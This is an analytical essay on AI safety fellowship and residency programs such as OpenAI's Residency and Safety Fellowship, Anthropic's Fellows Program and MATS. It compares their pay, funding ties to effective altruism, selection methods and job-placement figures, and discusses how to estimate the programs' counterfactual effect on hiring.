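Hart Andrin, a mathematician who had worked at hedge funds, was a resident at OpenAI in 2023 and stayed on. He cited the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which he had not worked on, as an example of a typical project. The researchers had a language model solve mathematics problems in steps and trained a second model to judge whether each step was correct. They could then generate many solutions to a problem and choose the one the second model rated highest. A solution that reached the right answer by luck after a mistaken step should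 be rated lower than one with sound reasoning throughout.

A resident on such a project might collect the training data, train the second model and work out why the results differed from the team's expectations. Andrin also warned that OpenAI's software often breaks because many people change it at once, and residents have to find out quickly who can help. Mentors can therefore see how a resident copes with the company's own code and colleagues. Anthropic's mentors learn less about this from fellows who work mostly with public tools.

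The session is less reliable about the earlier programs. Hehir said the Scholars program was for people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees, which doesn't match OpenAI's announcements at the time. She had joined OpenAI less than three years before the session, around the time it replaced the Scholars program.

### Pay and permanent jobs

In 2024, residents earned $210,000 a year, or $105,000 for the six-month residency. OpenAI also paid to relocate them to San Francisco and helped them get visas. Hehir said there were 10 to 20 residents at a time and that OpenAI expected to hire a little over 30 that year. Salaries for 30 residents would have cost about $3.2 million.

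In July 2025, Lazarus reported the same salary and an intake of around 30 a year. She quoted Hehir from an information session, apparently this one, so her article is weak evidence that the numbers were still current. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* posting listed pay of $18,300 a month, or $109,800 for six months, plus equity.

OpenAI has given only a vague account of how many residents stay. Hehir called the conversion rate "really high" but below 100%, and said OpenAI didn't aim for 100% because it took calculated risks on residents. She also said that every resident offered a permanent job had accepted, which is plausible, since residents had already left their previous work, moved to San Francisco and spent months doing the job. If so, the residents who didn't stay were those who received no offer.

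Lazarus wrote that nearly every resident "who performs well" gets an offer. This leaves out residents who didn't perform well, so the offer rate among all residents could be much lower. For example, if 30 people start, 20 perform well, and 19 of those 20 get offers, the offer rate is 95% among those who performed well and 63% among all residents.

In 2024, Hehir told applicants that residents on the same team wouldn't have to compete for a single job. OpenAI was more cautious in its 2026 posting, where it wrote that "some Residents may be considered" for permanent jobs, depending on their performance and on business needs. Under this wording, a resident could do well and still have to leave because the company has no suitable vacancy. The change may be ordinary legal caution, and it isn't evidence that fewer residents now stay.

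### Did residents join safety teams?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a safety placement rate for the Residency. Ward's case doesn't help estimate one, because he came through the earlier programs and returned directly to a permanent job. The way OpenAI assigned residents suggests that the Residency was a general research program from which some people may have gone into safety.

OpenAI's research organization then had a couple of hundred people, and residents could join any part of it, including the teams behind its image and video generators. Hehir asked candidates what interested them and mentioned safety as one possible answer. But she could place them only on teams with room, and OpenAI couldn't tell them much about its confidential projects. Andrin, who joined the Frontiers team, said he couldn't have chosen between teams beforehand because he didn't know what any of them did.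 Someone who wanted to work on safety would have had more control at MATS, where applicants choose among named mentors with stated research agendas.

In the 2026 posting, OpenAI was looking for future leaders in "AI research and development" and didn't mention safety teams or ask for an interest in safety. If a tenth of 30 residents joined safety teams each year, three people would do so. The real number could be higher or lower, but a program of this size could supply many of OpenAI's new researchers while sending very few into safety.

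The clearest exception to the general postings is a 2024 residency on the Model Behavior team. OpenAI said this team used alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a version that uses AI feedback, to make models "reflect fundamental values and improve creative intelligence".

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual method, the scores predict people's choices as follows:

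Chance that a person prefers answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is about 73%. If people choose B more often than the scores predict, training moves the scores closer together or reverses them. The researchers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. In the AI version, another model makes some or all of the comparisons.

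The same method can make a model safer or simply more appealing, depending on whether people prefer, for example, answers that admit uncertainty or livelier stories. The resident's possible tasks included testing creative intelligence, producing synthetic training data and helping designers and engineers turn prototypes into products. Some of this work may have concerned safety, but OpenAI's description emphasizes creativity and ChatGPT at least as much. A resident hired by this team would have learned alignment methods without necessarily joining a safety team in the sense used here.

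OpenAI has also reorganized its safety teams several times, which makes alumni harder to count. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, then dissolved it in May 2024. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A resident who joined Superalignment in January 2024 would have lost the team before finishing the six-month residency. They might have continued the research elsewhere in the company, so an accurate count would need to consider alumni's work as well as their team names.

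### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship on April 6 as a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners. It scheduled the program to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark. The priority areas include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents, severe misuse, privacy and ethics. Social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction can also apply.

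Fellows get credits for OpenAI's API, which lets them send requests to its models over the internet, but they have no access to its internal systems. They can use the API to test how a model responds to thousands of prompts or whether an agent follows its instructions. They can't use it to change a model's activations, so they would need an openly available model for research on activations, such as Nina Panickssery's work with Llama 2. They also can't study models that OpenAI hasn't released to them.

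According to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), OpenAI fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic offers its fellows the same stipend and about the same computing budget. An OpenAI fellow would receive about $81,000 over 21 weeks, compared with about $65,000 over four months at Anthropic. The stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, and an OpenAI resident's salary is only about 10% higher, though residents also receive equity and employee benefits.

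The two OpenAI programs differ more in whom they can accept. Exame reported that foreign applicants to the fellowship could qualify with certain student or exchange visas if they had permission to work, and that OpenAI would consider other cases individually. OpenAI can sponsor work visas for residents. A physicist living abroad might therefore find it easier to join the Residency, even if she wanted to work on safety.

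OpenAI had also funded outside safety research earlier, through its Superalignment Fellowship, which offered graduate students $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. It asked fellows for a short progress email every quarter and public results at the end. The new program adds regular mentoring, which gives OpenAI's researchers a much better chance to judge whether they would want a fellow as a colleague.

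OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company's treatment of safety. The Next Web questioned whether outside fellows could replace OpenAI's own alignment research. OpenAI had probably planned the program before the investigation appeared, since it already had a host organization, a timetable and an application form. The criticism matters to anyone hoping the fellowship will lead to a job, because fellows can join OpenAI's safety teams only if the company keeps hiring for them. The announcement doesn't mention permanent jobs.

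No cohort has completed the program yet, so it has no placement rate. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25, 2026, but doesn't appear to have published their names or how many it accepted.

### Constellation

OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Questions about applications go to a Constellation email address, so the nonprofit probably handles some of the administration. It already does similar work for Anthropic's fellowship.

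Constellation also runs its own five-month fellowship, Astra. The nonprofit reports in *Astra Fellowship* that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This figure is a poor guide to outcomes for OpenAI's fellows because Constellation selects Astra's fellows separately and gives them research managers and career support. The figure also isn't limited to jobs at frontier labs.

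Sharing a workspace could still affect where OpenAI's fellows go on to work. They may meet Anthropic's fellows, visiting mentors and people from Astra, and hear about jobs that OpenAI's researchers wouldn't mention. If an OpenAI fellow then joined Anthropic's safety team, OpenAI would have helped train a safety researcher for a frontier lab, but the share of its fellows who join OpenAI would be lower than if it had hired that person.

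## How far the participants came from effective altruism

MATS grew out of effective altruism and has relied on funders with ties to the movement. Anthropic's fellowship has weaker links to it, and OpenAI's Residency has almost no documented ones. None of the three seems to have published how many of its participants consider themselves effective altruists.

"EA-adjacent" can describe where a program's money came from, where it advertised, what motives it looked for, or what its participants believed. These don't always go together. For example, an engineer could hear about MATS on a podcast, live for three months on a stipend from an EA donor, and have no opinion about effective altruism.

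### Who paid

MATS thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and many donors on Manifund, a website where people fund projects, for supporting its winter 2023–24 program. It singled out Tristan Hume, one of Manifund's "regrantors", who decide which projects get other donors' money. MATS wrote that it couldn't have run the program without these donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest grantmaker with roots in effective altruism.

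MATS didn't say how much each donor gave, but its stipend rate gives a rough idea of the cost. Paying 63 fellows $30 an hour for ten 40-hour weeks comes to about $756,000:

63 × 10 × 40 × $30 = $756,000

A separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, offered these stipends. Housing, offices, computing and staff would have cost a lot more.

In an interview with Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Ryan Kidd said that MATS never took money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor until it collapsed in 2022. He recalled that FTX money was everywhere that summer and thought MATS was one of the few projects from the period to survive.

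Kidd gave part of the credit to how MATS dealt with Open Philanthropy. He tried to work out how the grantmaker made decisions, then built the mentor selection committee from the kind of experts it would consult. Haimes called this a possible red flag, since a program could end up choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd disagreed. He said Open Philanthropy had discussed with MATS early on which research it wanted to support, but MATS had chosen mentors without consulting it for at least two and a half years. He thought some other funders had been more selective.

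Both may be right, because a funder doesn't need to approve each mentor if the people it trusts are already on the committee. In winter 2023–24, the number of places also depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. The money therefore probably influenced which research MATS supported, but it is poor evidence of what any fellow believed.

Fellows who applied for grants themselves had a more direct connection to effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for 30 fellows to continue in 2024, is one of the movement's funds. But applying doesn't show that a fellow shared the movement's views, since someone who needs several months' rent will apply to whoever funds the work.

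Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own programs. Both have used Constellation, a nonprofit with a shared workspace in Berkeley, where their safety fellows share offices with many people from the EA and rationalist networks. In its May 2026 posting, Anthropic wrote that Constellation supports the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". It was also planning separate applications for the two groups. A fellow who came to make training faster might therefore have little contact with the EA and rationalist networks.

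### Where the programs found people

All five participants in the MATS pilot came from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, an introductory course run by EA Cambridge, so the pilot's recruitment was EA-adjacent. The participants spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then about two months on research projects. Kidd, one of the five, told Haimes that he had run an EA group at his Australian university for three or four years. It is not clear from this account whether the other four were themselves involved in EA.

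The course still mattered after the pilot. By winter 2023–24, anyone could apply, but MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, though it encouraged people who knew less to apply anyway. During the program, it ran a workshop on preparing for EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and held meetings for possible collaborators at the Bay Area conference. Fellows rated the conference more highly than any other networking event. A fellow could therefore have arrived with no connection to effective altruism and left with several, so finding a former fellow at an EA conference doesn't show how they first heard of MATS.

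MATS still advertises to effective altruists. In January 2026, three days before applications closed, it posted a long description of the program on the EA Forum and described its field as addressing one of the world's most urgent problems. It has also published retrospectives and answered critics on LessWrong.

MATS has also recruited more widely. For summer 2023, it advertised on Twitter and was mentioned on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected these applicants to be somewhat weaker on average, but at first did not see a large influx of them. Before the summer 2026 program, it sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI in general, but the host, Nathan Labenz, already had ties to MATS. He had donated to it and supported it as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk.

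These associations may have discouraged some mentors from joining MATS. In a 2024 comment on MATS's LessWrong retrospective, someone who worked in AI policy asked why the program had so little governance research. Kidd replied that MATS's obvious links to AI alignment and to "the Berkeley longtermist/rationalist scene" might put off governance researchers. (Longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the distant future.) He said MATS was considering how to support researchers who didn't want to affiliate with those communities.

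Recruiting these mentors had been difficult. MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers in summer 2023, and only one was interested. Before the next summer and winter programs, it approached 25, and seven were interested. But Kidd offered the association only as a possible reason, alongside the simpler explanation that other fellowships had already taken many of the available mentors. His remark was also about mentors, so it doesn't show whether the same reputation deterred applicants.

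Much less is known about where the labs' applicants came from. Anthropic's fellowship has appeared on ordinary job boards and on the website of the University of Southern California's engineering school. OpenAI created its Scholars program for people from underrepresented groups and looked for residents in fields such as physics and neuroscience. Effective altruists could have applied to any of these programs, but the labs haven't published how many did.

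### The motives they asked for

In winter 2023–24, MATS's ideal applicant wanted a career in AI safety "to mitigate catastrophic risk". By summer 2026, MATS was trying to measure a similar motivation. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks, and their rankings were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched a reference order. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, one of the unsigned analyses of that round, the aim was to find out whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons.

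The table divides applicants into five groups by score. The last column shows how many appeared on at least one mentor's list of preferred applicants, with the number of people calculated from the percentages.

| Score group | Applicants | Average score | On a mentor's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% (17) |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% (23) |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% (37) |
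| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% (47) |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% (64) |

Applicants in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to reach a mentor's list as those in the lowest. That doesn't prove MATS chose people for their motives. The scoring formula for the Empirical track had no separate term for motivation, and good researchers may have read more about AI risk. An applicant could also learn the expected order from a course without caring much about the risks.

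Among all applicants, a randomly chosen person on a mentor's list had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't on one about 65% of the time. Among Empirical applicants who had already reached the mentors, the figure was 61%, and the margins of error overlap. These figures come from the analysis itself, and they don't really support its conclusion that the score had most of its effect before applications reached the mentors. Mentors apparently also preferred people who saw the risks in roughly the expected way, or who had other qualities that went with that view.

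Taking part in the AI safety community made much less difference. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programs, identified the successful applicants only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The advantage of having a reference from an AI safety organisation suggests that knowing the right people helped more. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI reached a mentor's list 4.4% of the time, compared with 9.2% for everyone else. Applicants may or may not have met their contacts in the field through effective altruism.

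MATS continued to ask applicants about their motives, or something close to them. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes writing two essays for the autumn 2026 program, one about past experience and one about how the applicant thought about AI safety. The applicant applied because of MATS's reputation in the field and the research it had produced.

Anthropic changed the wording of its safety fellowship postings in 2026, though less than it first appears. In January, it wrote that applicants might be a good fit if they were "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". By May, Anthropic was recruiting for five tracks, and the general criterion was being motivated by "making sure AI is safe and beneficial for society as a whole". It also now described the career applicants should be excited to move into as "empirical AI research" instead of "empirical AI safety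 research".

But the sentence about catastrophic risks was still in the May posting. Anthropic had moved it into the criteria for the safety and security tracks, and left it out of those for machine learning performance, reinforcement learning and economics. The broader wording wasn't new. Both postings open with the company's standard description of itself, which says almost the same thing about society as a whole. Anthropic most likely needed a general criterion that would suit an economist or a performance engineer, and used its usual language.

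In both postings, Anthropic listed these motives as signs of a good fit rather than requirements, and it encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every qualification. Neither posting mentions effective altruism, and many people outside the movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

OpenAI asked residents for programming, mathematics and research ability, but not for an interest in safety. The new Safety Fellowship selects for an interest in safety research, but its priorities include privacy and ethics, which attract many researchers who have never been involved in effective altruism.

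### What the fellows believed

The best evidence about MATS fellows' motives is a rating their mentors gave them in winter 2023–24. In the discussion under MATS's retrospective, Kidd reported that the median fellow scored 8 out of 10 for "value alignment" and that 85% scored at least 6. He said the scale measured commitment to "principally reducing AI risk". A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by this but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient.

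The scale didn't measure whether a fellow belonged to the effective altruism movement. A fellow who thought effective altruism was foolish but was frightened of AI could score 10, while one who gave a tenth of their income to malaria charities but had come to MATS mainly for a publication could score 4.

Eight out of ten is a high score, but mentors had chosen these fellows, and fellows who wanted a recommendation had good reason to seem committed. Mentors at labs gave slightly lower ratings than the others. The complaint in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* about uncommitted participants may reflect a higher standard. Even the mentors rated about one fellow in seven at 5 or less.

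It is also hard for a mentor to judge someone's motives separately from their work. In later cohorts, mentors rated fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor, roughly the mentor's overall opinion of the fellow, explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with about 25% if the ratings had been unrelated.

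The published figures also allow an estimate for mission alignment alone. In summer 2025, the overall factor explained 66% of the variation across the four ratings, and mission alignment had a weight of 0.44 in it. The share of the variation in mission alignment that went with the overall factor was therefore:

0.44² × 4 × 66% ≈ 51%

The same calculation gives 49% to 61% for the other three cohorts. So roughly half of what mentors recorded as commitment was associated with their general opinion of the fellow. The rest could be a separate judgment about motives, or noise. Committed fellows may also do better research, which would make the ratings rise together even if mentors judged each quality fairly.

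Fellows' willingness to take part for less money is another clue. In a survey after summer 2023, when the stipend was $40 an hour, 35% of the alumni who responded said they would have done MATS for free. The average respondent would have accepted $13.50 an hour. These answers fit people who care about the work, but also people who expected MATS to lead to a well-paid job at a lab. When MATS asked some of them to explain their low figures, they mentioned savings, jobs to go back to, and the free food and housing. The survey also couldn't include people who never joined because the stipend was too small.

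I have found no comparable ratings for fellows at Anthropic or residents at OpenAI.

### Did more applicants mean less commitment?

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed MATS applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, although they fell for both of the winter programs in between. Some of the newcomers were probably attracted by lab salaries and had little interest in AI risk, so the share of applicants involved in effective altruism may have fallen as MATS grew. The analysis can't show whether it did, because it doesn't record how many applicants had any such involvement.

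Its education figures also don't show that a different kind of person was applying. The commentary describes a slow move towards less formally qualified applicants, with more bachelor's degrees and slightly fewer doctorates. In the table, however, the share with bachelor's degrees fell from 44% to 35% over the first four cohorts, while the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%. The share with doctorates then fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the education of a quarter of the applicants is missing from the table. The share with doctorates would have stayed at 28% only if about four in five of those applicants had one.

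A change in the mix of applicants needn't change the mix of fellows. Suppose 300 of 400 applicants were strongly committed to reducing AI risk in an early round, and 800 of 2,200 were in a later one. The committed share would have fallen from 75% to 36%, but a program with 126 places could still fill them all with committed people if it could recognise them well enough.

Some people involved in MATS's selection evidently wanted stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman argued for this. Reviewers had already scored applicants' motivation in summer 2025 and winter 2026, according to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The average of mentors' ratings, which include mission alignment, has stayed steady. This is only mild evidence against a large fall in fellows' commitment, because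 a rise in another rating could hide it.

It is clearer why the mix of participants in Anthropic's fellowship might have changed. Three of its five tracks no longer mention catastrophic risk in their criteria, so the program now openly recruits people with other motives, regardless of how many effective altruists still apply.

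## What the programs have in common and whether they cause the hires

Every program below accepts a small share of its applicants, and most later publish some information about participants' jobs. Astra and ARENA are nonprofit programs, included here for comparison.

| Program | Sponsor | Length | Access to lab systems | Who chooses the fellow | Best published job figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
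| MATS | Independent nonprofit | 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | None as standard | Mentors, after a central review | 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, at any employer |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | 4 months | Mainly public models | Anthropic | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety |
| OpenAI Residency | OpenAI | 6 months | Works inside the company as an employee | OpenAI | A "really high" share stay, in any kind of work |
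| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Almost 5 months | API credits only | OpenAI | None until a cohort finishes in February 2027 |
| Astra | Constellation | 5 months | None listed | Constellation | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety, at any employer |
| ARENA | ARENA, with a grant from Coefficient Giving | 4 to 5 weeks | None | ARENA | 6 of 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up, all offered before the course |

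The percentages in the last column can't be compared directly, because MATS and Astra count jobs anywhere in the field, while Anthropic counts only jobs at Anthropic.

The programs also share staff, mentors and participants. One team at Constellation supports Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and OpenAI's fellowship. Astra's mentor list includes two people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic who take part through their own companies' fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers nine fellowships, found that over 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, so two programs can both count the same person's later job.

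### Astra and ARENA

Astra fellows work in person at Constellation. They receive $8,400 a month, about half what Anthropic pays its fellows, and those doing experiments get roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation expects many of them to join organisations that take part in the program. Michael Chen, for example, worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris, now runs a team at Redwood Research, and has become an Astra mentor. Constellation's published job figure covers people who "are now working" full-time in AI safety. In a forum notice, Constellation claimed that 80% had "landed" such jobs, which would include anyone who has since left. Both figures cover a single cohort. USC Viterbi's *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) announced a second cohort in September 2025, but Constellation's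 *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* still used the first cohort's result to advertise the program that began a year later.

ARENA looks for good programmers who are likely to choose safety over general AI development. Its summer 2026 course received 571 applications, and 27 people started and 26 finished. At the end, six already had job offers, another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying for jobs, and five planned to apply. Two of those in hiring processes were there because they had been in ARENA's London workspace. ARENA called these two "counterfactual placements", but neither had been hired yet.

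ARENA's evidence on learning is better. Participants' average rating of their own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten, and for reinforcement learning it rose from 3.0 to 6.0. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching before the final project. One participant thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do it at all, and without ARENA, someone like that might never have learned the material.

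### Four ways to a job

A program can lead to a job by teaching people skills, certifying ability they already had, giving an employer a long trial of their work, or introducing them to the right people. Teaching adds to the number of people who can do safety work. A certificate or an introduction may only change which capable person gets hired, although it can also lead to a hire for a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

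MATS alumni cite improved skills slightly more often than any other benefit of the program. In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni who had got past a first round of interviews how the program had helped. Of those who answered, 49% cited improved research or technical skills, 38% cited recognisable career capital, and 8% said MATS hadn't contributed. If all 39 alumni who had got that far answered, these were 19, 15 and three people.

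The 8% probably underestimates how often MATS makes no difference. Alumni who applied for jobs and never got past the first round weren't part of this group, and they had the least reason to think the program had helped. Those who answered were also judging a program that had housed them, paid them and introduced them to friends.

In the 2025 MATS survey, respondents again mentioned skills slightly more often than a stronger résumé, 32 times to 30. They mentioned one-to-one support from MATS staff only 13 times. The written summary of these results incorrectly states that connections and résumés dominated the list and that skills were named less often. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the mistake in its overview of the same analyses.

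The analyst may have added up the résumé, connections and reference answers, which total 75 mentions against 32 for skills. But alumni could give several answers, so the 75 mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people, and three answers combined will usually get more mentions than one. The gap of two between skills and résumés is also too small to rank them.

Alumni can't easily separate the two either. One respondent in 2024 wrote that the skills they built and the workshop paper they wrote at MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. The paper was evidence of the skills, and a hiring manager would have seen only the paper. Among alumni who had published alignment research, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. So MATS probably gave many of them something new to show employers, even if they could have done the research before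 they arrived.

Some alumni thought they would have learned more elsewhere. A former machine learning engineer wrote that they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said they would have spent more time coding. Both compared MATS with a realistic alternative, which most of the survey questions didn't require.

Being accepted to a program can be evidence of ability before a fellow has done any research. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd listed MATS's selection process as one source of credibility, alongside a mentor's reference and a published paper. If acceptance alone were enough to impress employers, people who turned down a place should be hired nearly as often as those who took one. MATS could check this, although people who decline often already have a better offer.

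The best evidence for the value of a long trial comes from selection for MATS rather than from hiring. In the summer 2026 round, the central review turned down 14 people whom Neel Nanda had already trained. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, eight of the 14 still made a mentor's list of preferred applicants, compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Some or all of the eight may have been on Nanda's own list. He had seen their work, while the review was based on a written application. He may have noticed ability that the application didn't show, or he may have favoured people he knew.

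A lab faces the same problem when it reads a CV. Both the lab programs and Astra place people with the organisations that supervised them, which is what one would expect if the programs serve as long trials. But a fellow who spends months with one team also learns its methods and meets its members, so these hires are consistent with all four explanations.

Introductions matter to fellows. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. More respondents attributed a large part of the program's value to their peers (82%) than to mentorship (72%). In winter 2023–24, MATS found that lack of mentorship and lack of collaborators were among the career obstacles that had shrunk the most by the end of the program. MATS could apparently fix a lack of contacts in ten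 weeks, but publication record was still an obstacle for over 60% of fellows.

None of this shows that introductions produced more jobs than skills did. A collaborator may help with a paper without knowing of any vacancy. The surveys show that alumni valued all four kinds of help, but they can't show which kind a fellow could have done without.

### What the safety teams wanted

How much a program can change also depends on why teams weren't hiring its applicants already. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about the people the field needed. From these interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, described three types of researcher:

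- **Connectors** turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of experimental research. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger were among the examples.
- **Iterators** run experiments, learn from the results and quickly choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez was the main example.
- **Amplifiers** know enough about the research to contribute, but are most useful for managing people and projects.

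Safety teams at the frontier labs most wanted iterators, followed by amplifiers. They had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people with a strong machine learning background to work through it. They also needed very good software developers, because a newcomer can easily get lost in a lab's enormous codebase. Organisations of about 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers, because they had grown enough to need managers.

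Many people who applied to MATS and similar programs hoped to become connectors, but few organisations wanted more of them. An interviewee complained that there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. A program that trained these applicants to run experiments could make them much easier to employ, while spending three months on a new theory of alignment might not, even if the theory was interesting.

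Drawing on the interviews, yams and colleagues also wrote that "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting" in MATS's results, because useful safety research takes years to learn and the main program then lasted ten weeks. MATS found it more reliable to choose applicants who were 90% of the way there than to train even a fast learner from the beginning.

This is compatible with MATS having a large effect, even though it sounds like an admission that the program mostly selects people who would have succeeded anyway. If a lab won't hire anyone below a certain standard, it rejects an applicant who is 90% of the way there just as it rejects a beginner. Ten weeks of training could then get the stronger applicant hired, though it would make little difference to someone who was already good enough.

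Kidd's account in January 2026 suggests there were jobs for people who could meet that standard. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, was doubling. Hiring managers told him they had money and clearly needed staff, but found it very hard to hire because applicants weren't good enough.

He attributed part of the problem to how many people each manager supervised. Some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 reports, and he believed one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A manager with that many reports gains little from a new researcher who needs close supervision, so teams wanted people who could soon lead projects. This would explain why many people retrain for a few months and still can't get hired, including some of the MATS fellows who looked for lab jobs in 2024.

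Kidd has a stake in this claim because his program exists to meet the shortage, and employers in any field often complain about applicants. Still, if he is right about the unfilled jobs, a program that brings someone up to the standard can make a safety team bigger. If there are only a few vacancies and plenty of good applicants, the program mainly affects who gets hired. Both can be true at once, with senior jobs staying empty while hundreds of people compete for junior ones.

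The work that labs need may also be changing faster than the programs. Kidd thought iterators were still most in demand, but expected amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two as AI tools took over more of the coding. If so, three months of supervised experiments would prepare participants less fully for a lab job.

### How selection can inflate a placement rate

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a program, and 260 of them would find a job in AI safety within two years without it. The program admits 100 applicants (5%), and its selectors are good at recognising talent, so 70 of the 100 would have found jobs anyway. Two years later, 80 of the fellows have safety jobs.

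| | People | Would have found a safety job anyway | Found a safety job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Rejected | 1,900 | 190 | 190 |

The program can accurately report a placement rate of 80%, but its counterfactual effect is only 10 percentage points:

80% − 70% = 10 points

Comparing the fellows with all the rejected applicants gives a much worse estimate of the program's effect. Only 10% of the rejected applicants found safety jobs, so the program would appear to have raised its fellows' chances by 70 percentage points, but most of that gap comes from differences between the two groups that existed before the program began.

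The same 80% placement rate could also come from a very effective program. If only 20 of the 100 fellows would have found safety jobs anyway, the program would have raised the placement rate by 60 percentage points. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what the fellows would have done without the program, which the placement rate doesn't provide.

An admission rate of 5% is realistic. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 of the 2,203 applicants to MATS for summer 2026, or 4.9%, had accepted an offer at the time of its analysis. A guide that cleverhack cites puts acceptance at about 3–10% for selective full-time programs. The share who were already employable is unknown, but there are signs that it is substantial.

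Fellows' later success is partly predictable from their applications. Kidd said that people who came to MATS with more research experience did much better on average. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, a model based on application records was given pairs of fellows, one who later published and one who didn't, and identified the one who published about 72–78% of the time. The analyst tested the model on the same fellows used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for a new cohort.

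MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done that summer without the program, and let them choose more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Some would have struggled to pay for independent research or become discouraged, and MATS didn't ask how likely they thought they were to eventually get a safety job.

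People already in the field credit programs with changing their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes Coefficient Giving's surveys of lab employees, staff at other AI organisations and promising people early in their careers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named a program or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding among the four most important influences on their career. They weren't choosing from a list, so their answers are better evidence than ratings on a program's own feedback form. Respondents named university groups most often (25%).

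But these surveys mostly sampled people who had stayed in or near the field, so they would miss participants who tried a program and left. Even if someone is right that MATS was a major influence on their career, they may still have been likely to reach the same job by another route.

### A test at the cutoff

Programs could estimate their effect on hiring much better by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a program admits everyone who scores above a certain mark, applicants just below it should be almost as good as those just above. A sudden jump in later employment at that mark would then be due to the program.

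In practice, some people above the line decline their places and some below it get in from the waiting list. The estimate has to allow for that:

Effect = (job rate just above − job rate just below) ÷ (share attending just above − share attending just below)

Suppose 90% of applicants just above a program's admission cutoff attend, compared with 10% of those just below. Two years later, 59% of the first group and 51% of the second have safety jobs. The groups differ by 8 percentage points in employment and 80 in attendance, so the estimated effect of attending is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 percentage points.

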